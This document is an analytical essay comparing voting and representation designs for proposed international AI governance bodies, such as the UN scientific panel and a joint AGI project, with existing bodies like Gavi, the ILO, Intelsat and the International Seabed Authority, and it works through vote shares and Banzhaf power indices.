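The Western group has two and a half times as many members as it would if seats were allotted in proportion to the number of states. This is easier to justify on an advisory panel, where members speak only for themselves, than it would be on a council where they voted.

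The limit on nationality spreads seats more widely by citizenship than by workplace. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the maximum, but eight members hold posts at universities in the United States. Four of the eight African members work in Europe or North America. Princeton University has two members, also the maximum for one institution, and they count towards Senegal and Latvia. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that the limits might exclude world-class talent. The limits may have excluded some individuals, but the panel still has ties to American research.

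Twenty-six members work mainly at universities, seven at companies and five at other organisations, such as research institutes and non-profits. The page lists no current employer for the remaining two. Four of the company employees work for large American technology firms: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The EU is stricter and requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models.

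### How much influence governments should have

Negotiators at the UN agreed fairly easily that technology companies should not influence the panel, but they disagreed about governments. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

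Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is one side's account. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports public statements consistent with it. When the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark spoke for the EU and stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, called for their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance.

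Both sides had a reasonable concern. Readers may doubt the findings if governments can steer the experts, but governments may ignore a panel that takes no account of their circumstances, as Oweke points out. This is a particular risk for developing countries, where AI may raise different problems from the ones Western researchers study most.

The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, included two committees. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes them as an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. The final resolution provides for a single panel. Developing countries obtained "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments, but no body through which governments can guide the experts' work.

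The resolution also sets no rules for how the panel should vote, approve a report or handle disagreements among members. A plenary of all member states sets such rules at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and at its counterpart for biodiversity. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now work out the procedures themselves.

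The panel published its first report about four months after that first meeting. The members describe it as "a broad consensus" and do not expect every member to endorse every point. On a panel of 40, that could mean one person disagreed with a finding or ten did. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to state what share of members makes a consensus and to publish competing views where there is none. Any council that relied on the reports would need to know whether nearly all the experts supported a warning or only most of them.

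Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. But governments still influence its future through the General Assembly, which appoints the members and may decide at a review planned for 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate.

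### Letting governments edit the experts' report

Governments have much more control over the IPCC's reports. They help choose the questions, review the drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists are still responsible for assessing the evidence. Because the IPCC works by consensus, any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes.

This gives governments a reason to stand by the result, since they have all accepted the wording. It also takes time and invites political bargaining. Each IPCC report cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment that took six years would be little use for setting a training cap.

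Morse and colleagues, working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, designed a faster compromise for the UN before governments settled on the current panel. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report. Current employees of governments or companies would be ineligible, as would people who earned significant consulting income from either. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an Advisory Council, which would approve the choice of experts and review their report.

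The experts' text would be the default. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the members. On a council of 40, 27 states could rewrite a passage and 14 could block a change. A state that abstained would in effect help protect the experts' wording.

The table shows what would happen to a sentence that some of the 40 states wanted to remove. The last column applies the IPCC's consensus rule to a council of the same size.

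| States that want the sentence removed | Current UN panel | Oxford design | Consensus, as at the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays | It stays, and the state can add a footnote | The state can hold it up |
| 14 | It stays | It stays, but they can refuse the whole report | They can hold it up |
| 27 | It stays | They can remove it | They can hold it up |

The Oxford design gives experts strong protection when only a few governments object. For example, a single government with a large AI industry could not delete a warning about its own companies.

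However, Morse and colleagues also require a two-thirds majority to approve the finished annual report. Fourteen states could therefore block the whole report, even though they would need 13 more votes to change any of its wording. They could threaten to do this unless other members helped them amend a passage. The design's expert working groups would weaken this threat, because they publish their own reports twice a year without the council's approval, so much of the evidence would already be public if the annual report were rejected. The drafters could reduce the threat further by letting the experts publish the annual report under their own names if the council refused it.

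How states divided the 40 seats would also affect whether Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America could rewrite the report without European or North American support. If seats were proportional to the number of states in each region, as in the earlier table, the three regions would have 29 together, which is enough. If each region had eight seats, they would have 24, three too few. Morse and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each region three or four seats and opening the rest to general election, so either result is possible. They also want the leading AI countries to be on the council by custom.

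A two-thirds vote suits some parts of a report better than others. Governments have a fair claim to correct a passage about how AI affects their own economies, and they may know things the experts missed. They have a much weaker claim to vote on whether a model can evade its tests, but Morse and colleagues apply the same threshold to both.

### A political council beside a scientific commission

Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, propose an AI safety treaty with two separate bodies. A political council would decide how much risk the world should accept, and a scientific commission would assess the risks and benefits of AI. Unlike the UN panel, the commission would serve a council that could restrict AI systems and apply sanctions.

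They sketch four levels of risk:

- AI with negligible global risk would need no common restrictions.
- AI with manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI with tolerable but higher risk.
- Nobody could develop AI with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed.

The council would set the boundaries between these levels, and scientists would estimate which level a particular system belonged to. This would stop governments from denying a danger simply because a ban would be expensive. They would have to argue openly for accepting more risk.

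In practice, the separation would give the scientists a good deal of power. Suppose the council had decided that the chance of a catastrophe must be below one in 10,000. If the commission estimated the risk from a new model at one in 1,000, that estimate would stop the model unless the council changed its threshold, even if the commission's members had no vote on the council.

Scientists would often disagree about such estimates because methods for assessing the risk are, according to Cass-Beggs and colleagues, "still very much in their infancy". They propose basing decisions on the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. If reasonable estimates for a model ran from one in a million to one in 1,000, the council would act on one in 1,000. This is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, and it would give developers a reason to improve the science of risk evaluation.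 But a few pessimistic experts could block a model that most of their colleagues considered safe. The commission would need a clear rule for deciding which estimates were reasonable, and it would need to publish its reasons for leaving any out.

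## Seats for civil society and companies

Civil society groups and companies usually ask for seats on a council because its decisions affect them or the people they speak for, whereas experts would sit on it because of what they know. Civil society here means non-profit organisations outside government, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions.

No AI council has given civil society or companies a vote, so the evidence comes from three other organisations. Gavi funds vaccines for poor countries, the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) sets standards for working conditions. They are imperfect models because Gavi and the Global Fund mostly decide how to spend money, ILO Conventions bind only the states that ratify them, and none of the three can order a company to shut down a product.

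### Votes, speaking rights and documents

A seat without a vote can still carry the right to speak, to read the council's papers, or both. At GCERF, a Geneva fund that supports local work against violent extremism, non-voting board members receive all the board's papers and may speak at every meeting, while observers may speak only if the chair lets them (*Governance Documents Part 1*, 2015). Observers on the Investors Council of CEPI (2022), a coalition that funds vaccine research, may attend meetings but cannot vote, join working groups or receive Board papers.

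Access to documents would matter a good deal on an AI council. A campaign group that first heard of a proposed training cap at the meeting would have no time to check the calculations behind it. Companies pose a different problem, because inspection reports would contain their competitors' secrets. A council could reasonably let a company speak without seeing those reports, and let a civil society member read them under a duty of confidentiality.

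Even speaking rights can be hard to win. An early draft of the UN's terms for its scientific panel and Global Dialogue opened the dialogue fully to non-government participants. By June 2025, negotiators had limited them to a single plenary segment, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have the leading role. If governments resist outside participation in a non-binding dialogue, they will probably resist outside votes on binding limits even more.

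### Who speaks for civil society

A campaign group on the council could raise complaints that governments neglect. For example, a government that profits from a large AI industry may be slow to speak up for people whom AI has harmed. Delegates surveyed in a study that Forethought summarises tended to see international organisations as more legitimate when non-state actors had access. But voters did not choose the campaign group and cannot remove it.

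The Global Fund partly avoids this problem by linking seats to people it can identify. Its bylaws (Global Fund, 2022) give three of the 20 voting seats to members from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). One member represents NGOs in developing countries, another represents NGOs in developed countries, and the third must live with HIV/AIDS or come from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Each constituency decides how to pick its member, although the Board may set minimum standards.

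Gavi checks each constituency's choice more closely. Under its *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), each constituency runs its own selection, and a committee can reject a candidate who lacks the required skills or whose constituency broke its own selection rules. The constituency may then appeal to the full Board, which makes the formal appointment. A constituency can replace its representative at any time, but normally loses the seat after leaving it empty for more than a year.

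Global Health Hub Germany's *Call for Nominations* (2025) explains that a civil society seat on one of Gavi's committees belongs to an organisation, not an individual. Representatives can report back to the groups they represent. After the Global Fund's Board meeting in July 2026, for example, the Fund's developing-country NGO delegation published *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) for organisations that had not attended.

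It is less clear whose interests these members should put first. The Global Fund's bylaws make them representatives of their constituencies but also require them to act in the Fund's best interests. *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (Rivers 2014) lists this divided loyalty among the Board's problems. Rivers founded Aidspan, an independent watchdog of the Fund, and attended the Fund's board meetings for a decade.

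Each ILO member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and each votes independently. Governments nominate the employer and worker delegates, but the ILO constitution requires them to agree on the names with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist. The conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote if the government has broken this rule.

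Under the ILO's rules, if a government sends a worker delegate but no employer delegate, the worker can speak but not vote, and the same applies the other way round. This keeps the two sides balanced, because a government cannot gain by sending only the side it prefers. But it also means that a government could deny a troublesome union its vote by leaving the employer's place empty.

None of these methods would transfer easily to AI. The Global Fund can look for people who live with one of three diseases, and the ILO can ask how many workers a union represents. AI affects nearly everyone, in different ways. A single civil society member could not speak for both a translator who has lost work to AI and might welcome a lower training cap, and a patient who is waiting for a new drug and might want a higher one.

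An AI council could define narrower constituencies, such as trade unions and consumer groups, and let each run its own selection, subject to a check like Gavi's. It should expect to revise the arrangement. In 2026, almost 18 years after Gavi adopted its statutes, its Governance Committee was still reviewing how the civil society constituency organises itself (Gavi, *Governance Committee Chair Report*, 2026).

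### Companies that would gain or lose from a decision

A council would need to hear from AI developers, because they know how their systems work and would have to carry out an order to stop one. Developers can also choose a representative fairly easily. Gavi, for example, has a seat for vaccine makers in developing countries, and the executive committee of their trade body fills it with the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company (DCVMN, 2014). Manufacturers in industrialised countries have a separate seat.

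Giving companies seats is difficult because they have money at stake in the council's decisions. Gavi's Board faced this problem in 2011, when it was considering funding vaccines against more diseases. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) describes how the manufacturers' delegations had to leave the room before the discussion. The delegations thought this was too harsh, because they could have told the Board how long production would take and were not the only members with an interest in the outcome.

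Later, the Board let manufacturers stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. It then extended the rule to every organisation that might receive money as a result of a decision. Manufacturers also gave up their seat on Gavi's smaller Executive Committee in 2012, which the Board's chair expected to simplify decisions, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012).

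Under Gavi's rule, an AI company could rarely vote on the most important questions. A change to the training cap would affect every leading developer, and an order to stop one company's model would help its competitors. The company could vote on little besides the budget and the choice of chair. A seat with a right to speak but no vote would give almost the same result and spare the council an argument about conflicts of interest before each decision.

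Speaking rights would still be valuable. Before stopping a widely used model, a council would want the developer to explain which services depended on the model and how quickly they could switch to something else.

### When non-government votes decide

At Gavi, companies and civil society have too few votes to change a result without many allies. Its board has 27 voting members: 18 representatives and nine independent individuals (Gavi, 2026). Under its statutes, donor and developing-country governments have five seats each, manufacturers have two, and the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, research institutes and civil society have one each (Gavi, 2018).

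Gavi's Board tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 27 vote, 18 votes pass a decision and ten block it. The ten governments can block any decision by voting together, but they need eight other votes to pass one. The manufacturers and the civil society member together would need seven allies to block a decision.

The Global Fund gives NGOs a stronger position by dividing its 20 votes into two groups of ten. One group has eight donors, a company representative and a private foundation. The other has seven developing countries and the three NGO members. If the Board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs support from two-thirds of the members present in each group, or seven votes in each when everyone attends.

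The seven developing-country governments can pass a motion in their group without the NGOs only if all seven agree. If one disagrees, the three NGO members can join it to block the motion. If two of the governments are absent, the threshold falls to six of the eight members present, and the NGOs can block the motion alone. The company and the foundation have less power, since they need two donors to join them to block a motion when everyone attends.

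Four members of either group can therefore stop a motion that the other 16 support. Rivers writes that delegations have occasionally threatened to organise such a block to get their way. He thinks the rule was needed at first to stop rich governments pushing through whatever they wanted, but that two-thirds of the whole Board would now be enough. A block would then take seven members, and the NGOs would need four allies instead of one, so Rivers's change would speed up decisions partly by making it harder for the NGOs to block them.

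GCERF's founders considered a similar pair of voting groups, but its proposed bylaws gave each constituency one vote and required only a majority.

The ILO gives employers and workers a much larger share of the votes than companies and civil society have at Gavi or the Global Fund. When every state sends a full delegation, governments have half the votes at the conference, and employers and workers have a quarter each. A Convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so even if all the governments agree, they need the support of a third of the other delegates. To block a Convention, employers need just over one government delegate in six to vote with them.

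In 2005, employers also stopped a Convention by abstaining. The Convention, meant to protect people who work in fishing, received the required two-thirds majority at the conference, but the whole employers' group and many government delegates abstained, so the vote was invalid for lack of a quorum. *Work In Fishing*, published by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers, reports that the quorum was 297 and that the vote narrowly missed it.

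Abstentions did not count towards the quorum, so the Convention would probably have passed if a few of the employers who abstained had voted against it instead. Two years later, delegates adopted a Convention on fishing work by 437 votes to two, with 22 abstentions, according to Scoop's *ILO Adopts New Labour Standards For Fishing Sector* (2007). The employers had not acted alone, but their abstention evidently helped to delay the protections. An AI council could prevent this tactic by counting everyone present towards the quorum, whether or not they vote.

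The fishing vote is an unusually clear case. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often non-government votes have changed an outcome at any of the three organisations. Such a count would also miss much of the non-government members' influence, because Gavi and the Global Fund both try to decide by consensus, and members may rewrite a proposal to satisfy an NGO or a company before anyone calls a vote.

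ILO governments have kept extra control over some decisions. For example, admitting certain new members requires the votes of two-thirds of all delegates attending the conference and two-thirds of the government delegates present and voting. An AI council could use a similar rule for shutdown orders, because governments would have to enforce them.

### Two votes for states, one for companies

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed giving votes to AI companies. Its plan, *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, is undated but cites sources up to 2023. The forum would include the G20 group of major economies and any other state that is home to a developer above a set level of computing power. Companies above that level would be full voting members, while academics and civil society would only advise.

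FAIRR would set common standards without a treaty, and national regulators would decide whether to adopt them. Giving companies votes in such a body is less risky than giving them votes on a council that could order a shutdown.

Under SCSP's plan, states together would have twice as many votes as the companies. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosted, with a minimum of one vote. Suppose FAIRR had 20 states and 16 companies, of which ten were American, four Chinese, one French and one British. If each company had one vote and gave its home state one vote, the votes would be as follows.

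| Members | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 21% |
| China | 4 | 8% |
| France and the United Kingdom | 2 | 4% |
| 16 states without a qualifying company | 16 | 33% |
| American companies | 10 | 21% |
| Chinese companies | 4 | 8% |
| French and British companies | 2 | 4% |
| Total | 48 | 100% |

States have 32 of the 48 votes, exactly two-thirds. SCSP does not specify what majority a decision needs. If it needed at least two-thirds, the states could pass anything without the companies, but if it needed more than two-thirds, the states would need 33 votes, and the companies could block any decision by voting together.

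Under the "at least" rule, the states could outvote the companies only if they all agreed. If even one state with a single vote sided with the companies, there would be 17 votes against the motion and it would fail. In practice, the companies would be close to having a veto under either wording.

A simple majority would not solve this, because the companies could then pass decisions with only nine of the states' 32 votes. The United States alone could supply those nine, so it and the companies could outvote the other 19 states. The American government and American companies together would also have 20 votes, enough to block any two-thirds decision.

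Allocating votes per company would give governments a reason to want more companies above the threshold. A government could subsidise a national champion, persuade a foreign developer to move its headquarters, or favour splitting one large developer into two if both parts would still qualify. Developers just below the threshold would have a reason to acquire more computing power, which could add to the risks the council is meant to limit.

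SCSP would partly offset this by tying states' budget contributions to their votes, so states would pay more for extra votes. But a major power could easily afford them. A company-based count would also leave out AI systems that governments build themselves, since only private developers would bring votes to their home states.

SCSP hopes that academic and civil society advisers would balance the companies' interests. That is a lot to expect of people without votes.

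### Shared and equal votes

Other proposals give civil society votes alongside companies. In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) suggests that the two groups share 200 votes in an assembly of states. Each state would have at least 25, 50 or 100 votes, depending mainly on its AI capabilities, and many would receive more.

The weight of those 200 votes would depend on how many states joined. If the organisation began with two states in the top tier, four in the middle and eight in the bottom, the states would have at least 600 votes, and non-government members would have up to a quarter of the total. If 193 states joined, with ten in the top tier and 50 in the middle, the non-government share would fall below 3%. Companies and civil society would also have to compete for the 200 votes, which Christoph proposes dividing according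 to expertise and representation.

Christoph requires two-thirds of the votes for critical decisions but bars any member or coalition from using more than 40%. If every group that votes the same way counts as a coalition, no critical decision could pass. If only formal alliances count, members could avoid the cap by voting together without a formal alliance.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* goes further and calls for equal representation of states, industry, researchers and civil society. It gives no seat numbers or voting threshold. The table compares this proposal with SCSP's plan and the three existing organisations, on the assumption that equal representation means equal votes.

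| Body or proposal | Governments | Companies | Civil society | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi Board | 37% | 7% | 4% | 52% |
| Global Fund Board | 75% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| ILO conference | 50% | 25% (employers) | 25% (workers) | None |
| SCSP | 67% | 33% | None | None |
| Bayer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% (researchers) |

Under Bayer's proposal, companies would have the same share of votes as employers have at the ILO, but governments would have only half their ILO share. The other three groups combined could outvote all governments, even under a two-thirds rule. Companies and researchers would together have half the votes, which would be a concern if many of the researchers depended on company money.

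Bayer lets states veto foundational standards but not technical enforcement. It is unclear whether a single state could use this veto or only the states as a group. If a single state could, the United States or China could block a standard that everyone else supported, and the equal division of votes would matter much less. A pause order looks more like enforcement than a foundational standard, so governments might have no veto over the decision they cared about most.

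They would have to accept this only if the organisation could enforce its rules without them. Bayer proposes to do so by licensing APIs, the online connections through which customers use powerful models. A developer that broke the rules would lose its licence. Bayer also proposes safeguards against capture, such as rotating seats and rights of appeal.

Licensing could work against a company that sells access to its models online. Bayer acknowledges that developers could evade it by using unregistered connections or running models in closed systems. A developer could also train a model above the cap and keep it for internal use without needing a licence. To stop that training run, the government of the country hosting the data centre would probably have to act, and that government would share a quarter of the votes with all other states.

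## Weighted votes and separate chambers

A council can favour powerful states through its voting rules as well as its allocation of seats. It can weight votes by money paid, population or another measure. It can also divide members into chambers, each of which must accept a decision before it passes. Drafters use both methods to attract states that would refuse an equal vote. A state with 52% of the votes can pass motions alone, while a state that dominates a chamber can only block them.

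### Share of votes and share of power

Suppose three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs more than half of the 100. Any two of them can pass it, so the state with two votes has as much power as each of the others.

Weighted voting can also give a country a vote that never affects the result. In the original Council of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

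The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures this kind of power. It covers every group of members that could vote for a motion. A member is decisive in a group if the motion passes with its vote and fails without it. A member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

For example, a council might have four states, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. Under a simple majority, seven of the 16 possible groups can pass a motion: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. A member is decisive if its group could not pass the motion without it. Both members of AB are decisive, but only A is decisive in ABC, because the group would still have a majority after losing either B or C. Across the seven groups, members are decisive 12 times, and A accounts for five of these, or 42%.

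| State | Votes | Decisive in (simple majority) | Banzhaf index | Decisive in (two-thirds) | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 groups | 42% | 5 groups | 50% |
| B | 30 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 30% |
| C | 20 | 3 | 25% | 1 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 1 | 8% | 1 | 10% |

Under a simple majority, B has 50% more votes than C but the same power. Under a two-thirds rule, C has no more power than D, which has half its votes. A gains a veto because the other three have only 60 votes in total. Only five groups can now pass a motion, and A is decisive in the same number of groups as before. A's index rises because C has lost power, but A is no better at getting its own proposals through.

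The index treats every group as equally likely, but in real councils some groups are more likely to form than others. If B and C were allies who always voted together, their 50 votes would give them 60% of the power under a simple majority. A's share would drop from 42% to 20%, the same as D's.

### Forethought's joint AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed plan for weighted votes on AI. It sets out who would own a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how the owners would vote. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

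Its nine founders would be the five countries that already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes" (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. Taiwan could invest but would not be a founder, which Forethought hopes would make it easier for China to join. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

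Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Non-member countries that accepted the same restriction would be "in good standing" and would receive some shares without paying for them.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and later buyers could acquire the remaining 23%. Votes would follow equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could therefore make those decisions alone, which gives it a Banzhaf index of 100% on them. The other founders would have no voting power on them, despite their investment.

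It would take a two-thirds majority to make major decisions, including when to deploy a model, whether to release its parameters and what fundamental principles it should follow. Forethought does not specify which shares count towards the two-thirds, although the outcome depends on this.

| Shares that count | Total | Two-thirds | US share of the total | What the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
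| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 52% | 14.7 more |
| All except 23 held by companies | 77 | 51.3 | 67.5% | Nothing more |
| As above, but also without the 10 for countries in good standing | 67 | 44.7 | 77.6% | Nothing more |

If all equity counts and carries votes, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, just over the two-thirds required. If any founder with more than a third of a percentage point withheld its vote, the United States would need votes from outside the group, such as from later buyers, who would have up to 23%.

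If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, enough to reach two-thirds on its own. Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points, though 12 would be enough if countries in good standing had no votes either. Those countries may well have none, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

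The United States might even start with a two-thirds majority. Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages, so the issued shares would total only 77% before the first sale. If votes followed issued shares, the United States would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one percentage point.

Counting company shares towards the total would have the opposite effect. Suppose companies held 23% of the equity and neither they nor countries in good standing could vote, but a major decision still needed two-thirds of all equity. The founders would hold the only 67 votes, and a decision would need 66.7 of them, so nearly every founder would have a veto. The same sale of shares to companies could therefore let the United States decide without its partners or require it to get the agreement of almost all of them, depending on whether those shares counted towards the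 total.

To guard against American control, the main part of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The founders would in effect form a chamber in which New Zealand's vote counted as much as that of the United States. The United States would need the support of five of its eight partners to pass a decision, and any four of them could block it.

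However, the draft treaty text at the end of the proposal omits this test. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement and treaty amendments. If company shares did not count, the United States might be able to rewrite the treaty alone. The omission may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the proposal as a work in progress. The other founders would have good reason to insist on the test, because it protects them much better than their 15% does. The proposal also offers them some physical protection through kill switches and divided model weights.

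Countries outside the founding group would have even less protection. If all equity counted and carried votes, later buyers and countries in good standing would together have 33%, a third of a percentage point short of what they would need to block a decision that all the founders supported. China could buy at most 23%, so it would have no veto.

The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, acknowledges in a footnote that most of the world would be underrepresented, but defends the arrangement as perhaps the best the United States would accept. The author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

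### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States could have built a system alone but wanted a Cold War success that would also win over developing countries. Congress committed the country to a global system in August 1962. Two years later, the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the globe in 1969.

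Votes depended on expected use of the satellite system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within the United States also counted, so traffic with Hawaii and Guam increased the American share. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61 of the 100 votes, the United Kingdom 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

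As more countries joined, every existing share would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers could have no more than 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1%, but then the American share could have fallen just below half, which US negotiators evidently wanted to avoid.

Intelsat's governing committee tried to act unanimously. If it failed, most questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with 61 votes, could win alone. But decisions on 14 important matters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which came to 73.5.

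For some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them. The United States therefore needed some European support at first, but after 60 days it could go ahead with only those three allies. The United Kingdom's 8.4 votes were not quite enough on their own.

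The Banzhaf index shows how much the lower requirement mattered. The table treats the European members as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another.

| Bloc | Votes | Power when 12.5 extra votes are needed | Power when 8.5 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50% | 60% |
| European members | 30.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 0% | 20% |

A difference of four votes cut Europe's power from half to a fifth and gave the three smaller allies, which had had none, as much as Europe. But the European members did not have to vote together, a freedom that Forethought notes the United Kingdom had insisted on. Members settled most questions without a vote, although everyone would have known who could win one.

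The committee's quorum was the votes of its largest member, the United States, plus 8.5, so a meeting required both the United States and other members.

In exchange for this control, the United States agreed to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. Its partners expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen their position. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the member states had accepted it, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971).

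It capped the American share at 40%, which was still more than a third and so normally enough to block a two-thirds vote. But the new board could also pass a decision if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three other governors to be sure of blocking anything.

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power and later give up some of what remains. It is weaker evidence that weighted votes can attract a reluctant major power, because the United States decided to create an international system before consulting any partners.

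Negotiating twice may also suit AGI less well than it suited satellites. Forethought's treaty would be replaced within five years of AGI's development, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the project might already have made its most important decisions about how AGI behaves and who can use it. Intelsat's European members could wait because they expected to catch up. The other founders of an AGI project might find the United States much harder to bargain with the second time. But the United States needs allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it depends on them for chips and chipmaking machines. Those allies could use that leverage to demand better terms at the start.

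### The chambers of the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Each of the 36 states on its Council has one vote, but the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) divides most of them into four chambers. If members cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting, and it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

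The table uses the Council's 2026 membership, from the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026). The minerals are those that mining companies hope to extract from the seabed.

| Chamber | Members in 2026 | Votes that block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Major consumers or importers of the minerals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 of 4 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea | 3 of 4 |
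| Major exporters of the minerals | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 of 4 |
| Developing states elected for special interests or by region | About 20 states | 11 of 20 |

Three states in the same small chamber can block a decision that 13 states would have to vote together to block if there were no chambers. The fourth chamber helps developing states less, lowering the number they need to block a decision from 13 to 11. Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom hold regional seats but are not developing states, so they belong to no chamber and their votes count only towards the overall two-thirds majority.

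A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. India, for example, has a large population and is a major consumer of the minerals, but it votes only with the investors. This prevents one country from blocking decisions in two chambers.

Under the Agreement, if the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject, because a tie in their chamber is not a majority. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally passes after 60 days. An AI council that copied these rules for training licences would find it very hard to refuse a licence that its technical staff had recommended, so the chambers would protect developers instead of protecting countries from new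 restrictions.

### The empty American seat

The Agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that had the world's largest economy when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect in November 1994. That country is the United States, and the seat cannot pass to another country if the ranking changes, unlike the IAEA's seats for advanced nuclear states.

The United States has never taken its seat in the consumers' group. When Italy won re-election to the group in July 2026, the International Seabed Authority's decision (2026) recorded that Italy would give up its place if the United States joined. The United States would qualify even without the special clause. The International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026) puts its share of world consumption of the minerals at 4.3%, more than twice what is required.

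American negotiators accepted the chambers, but the treaty has never received the two-thirds support it needs in the Senate. The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that October. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 108-10* states that the Agreement changed the mining rules "in ways that met the objections of the United States". The Convention and the Agreement both took effect without the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The official record does not support the account in Forethought's review of international organisations, which reports that the United States wanted weighted votes and refused to join when it got chambers.

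Americans still disagreed about the voting rules. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* argues that one country can block a decision alone only where the rules require consensus, as they do for mining regulations. On other decisions, the United States would need allies. If it replaced Italy today, it would share a chamber with China, Japan and Russia. Japan's support would not be enough to block a decision, and the United States would also need China or Russia.

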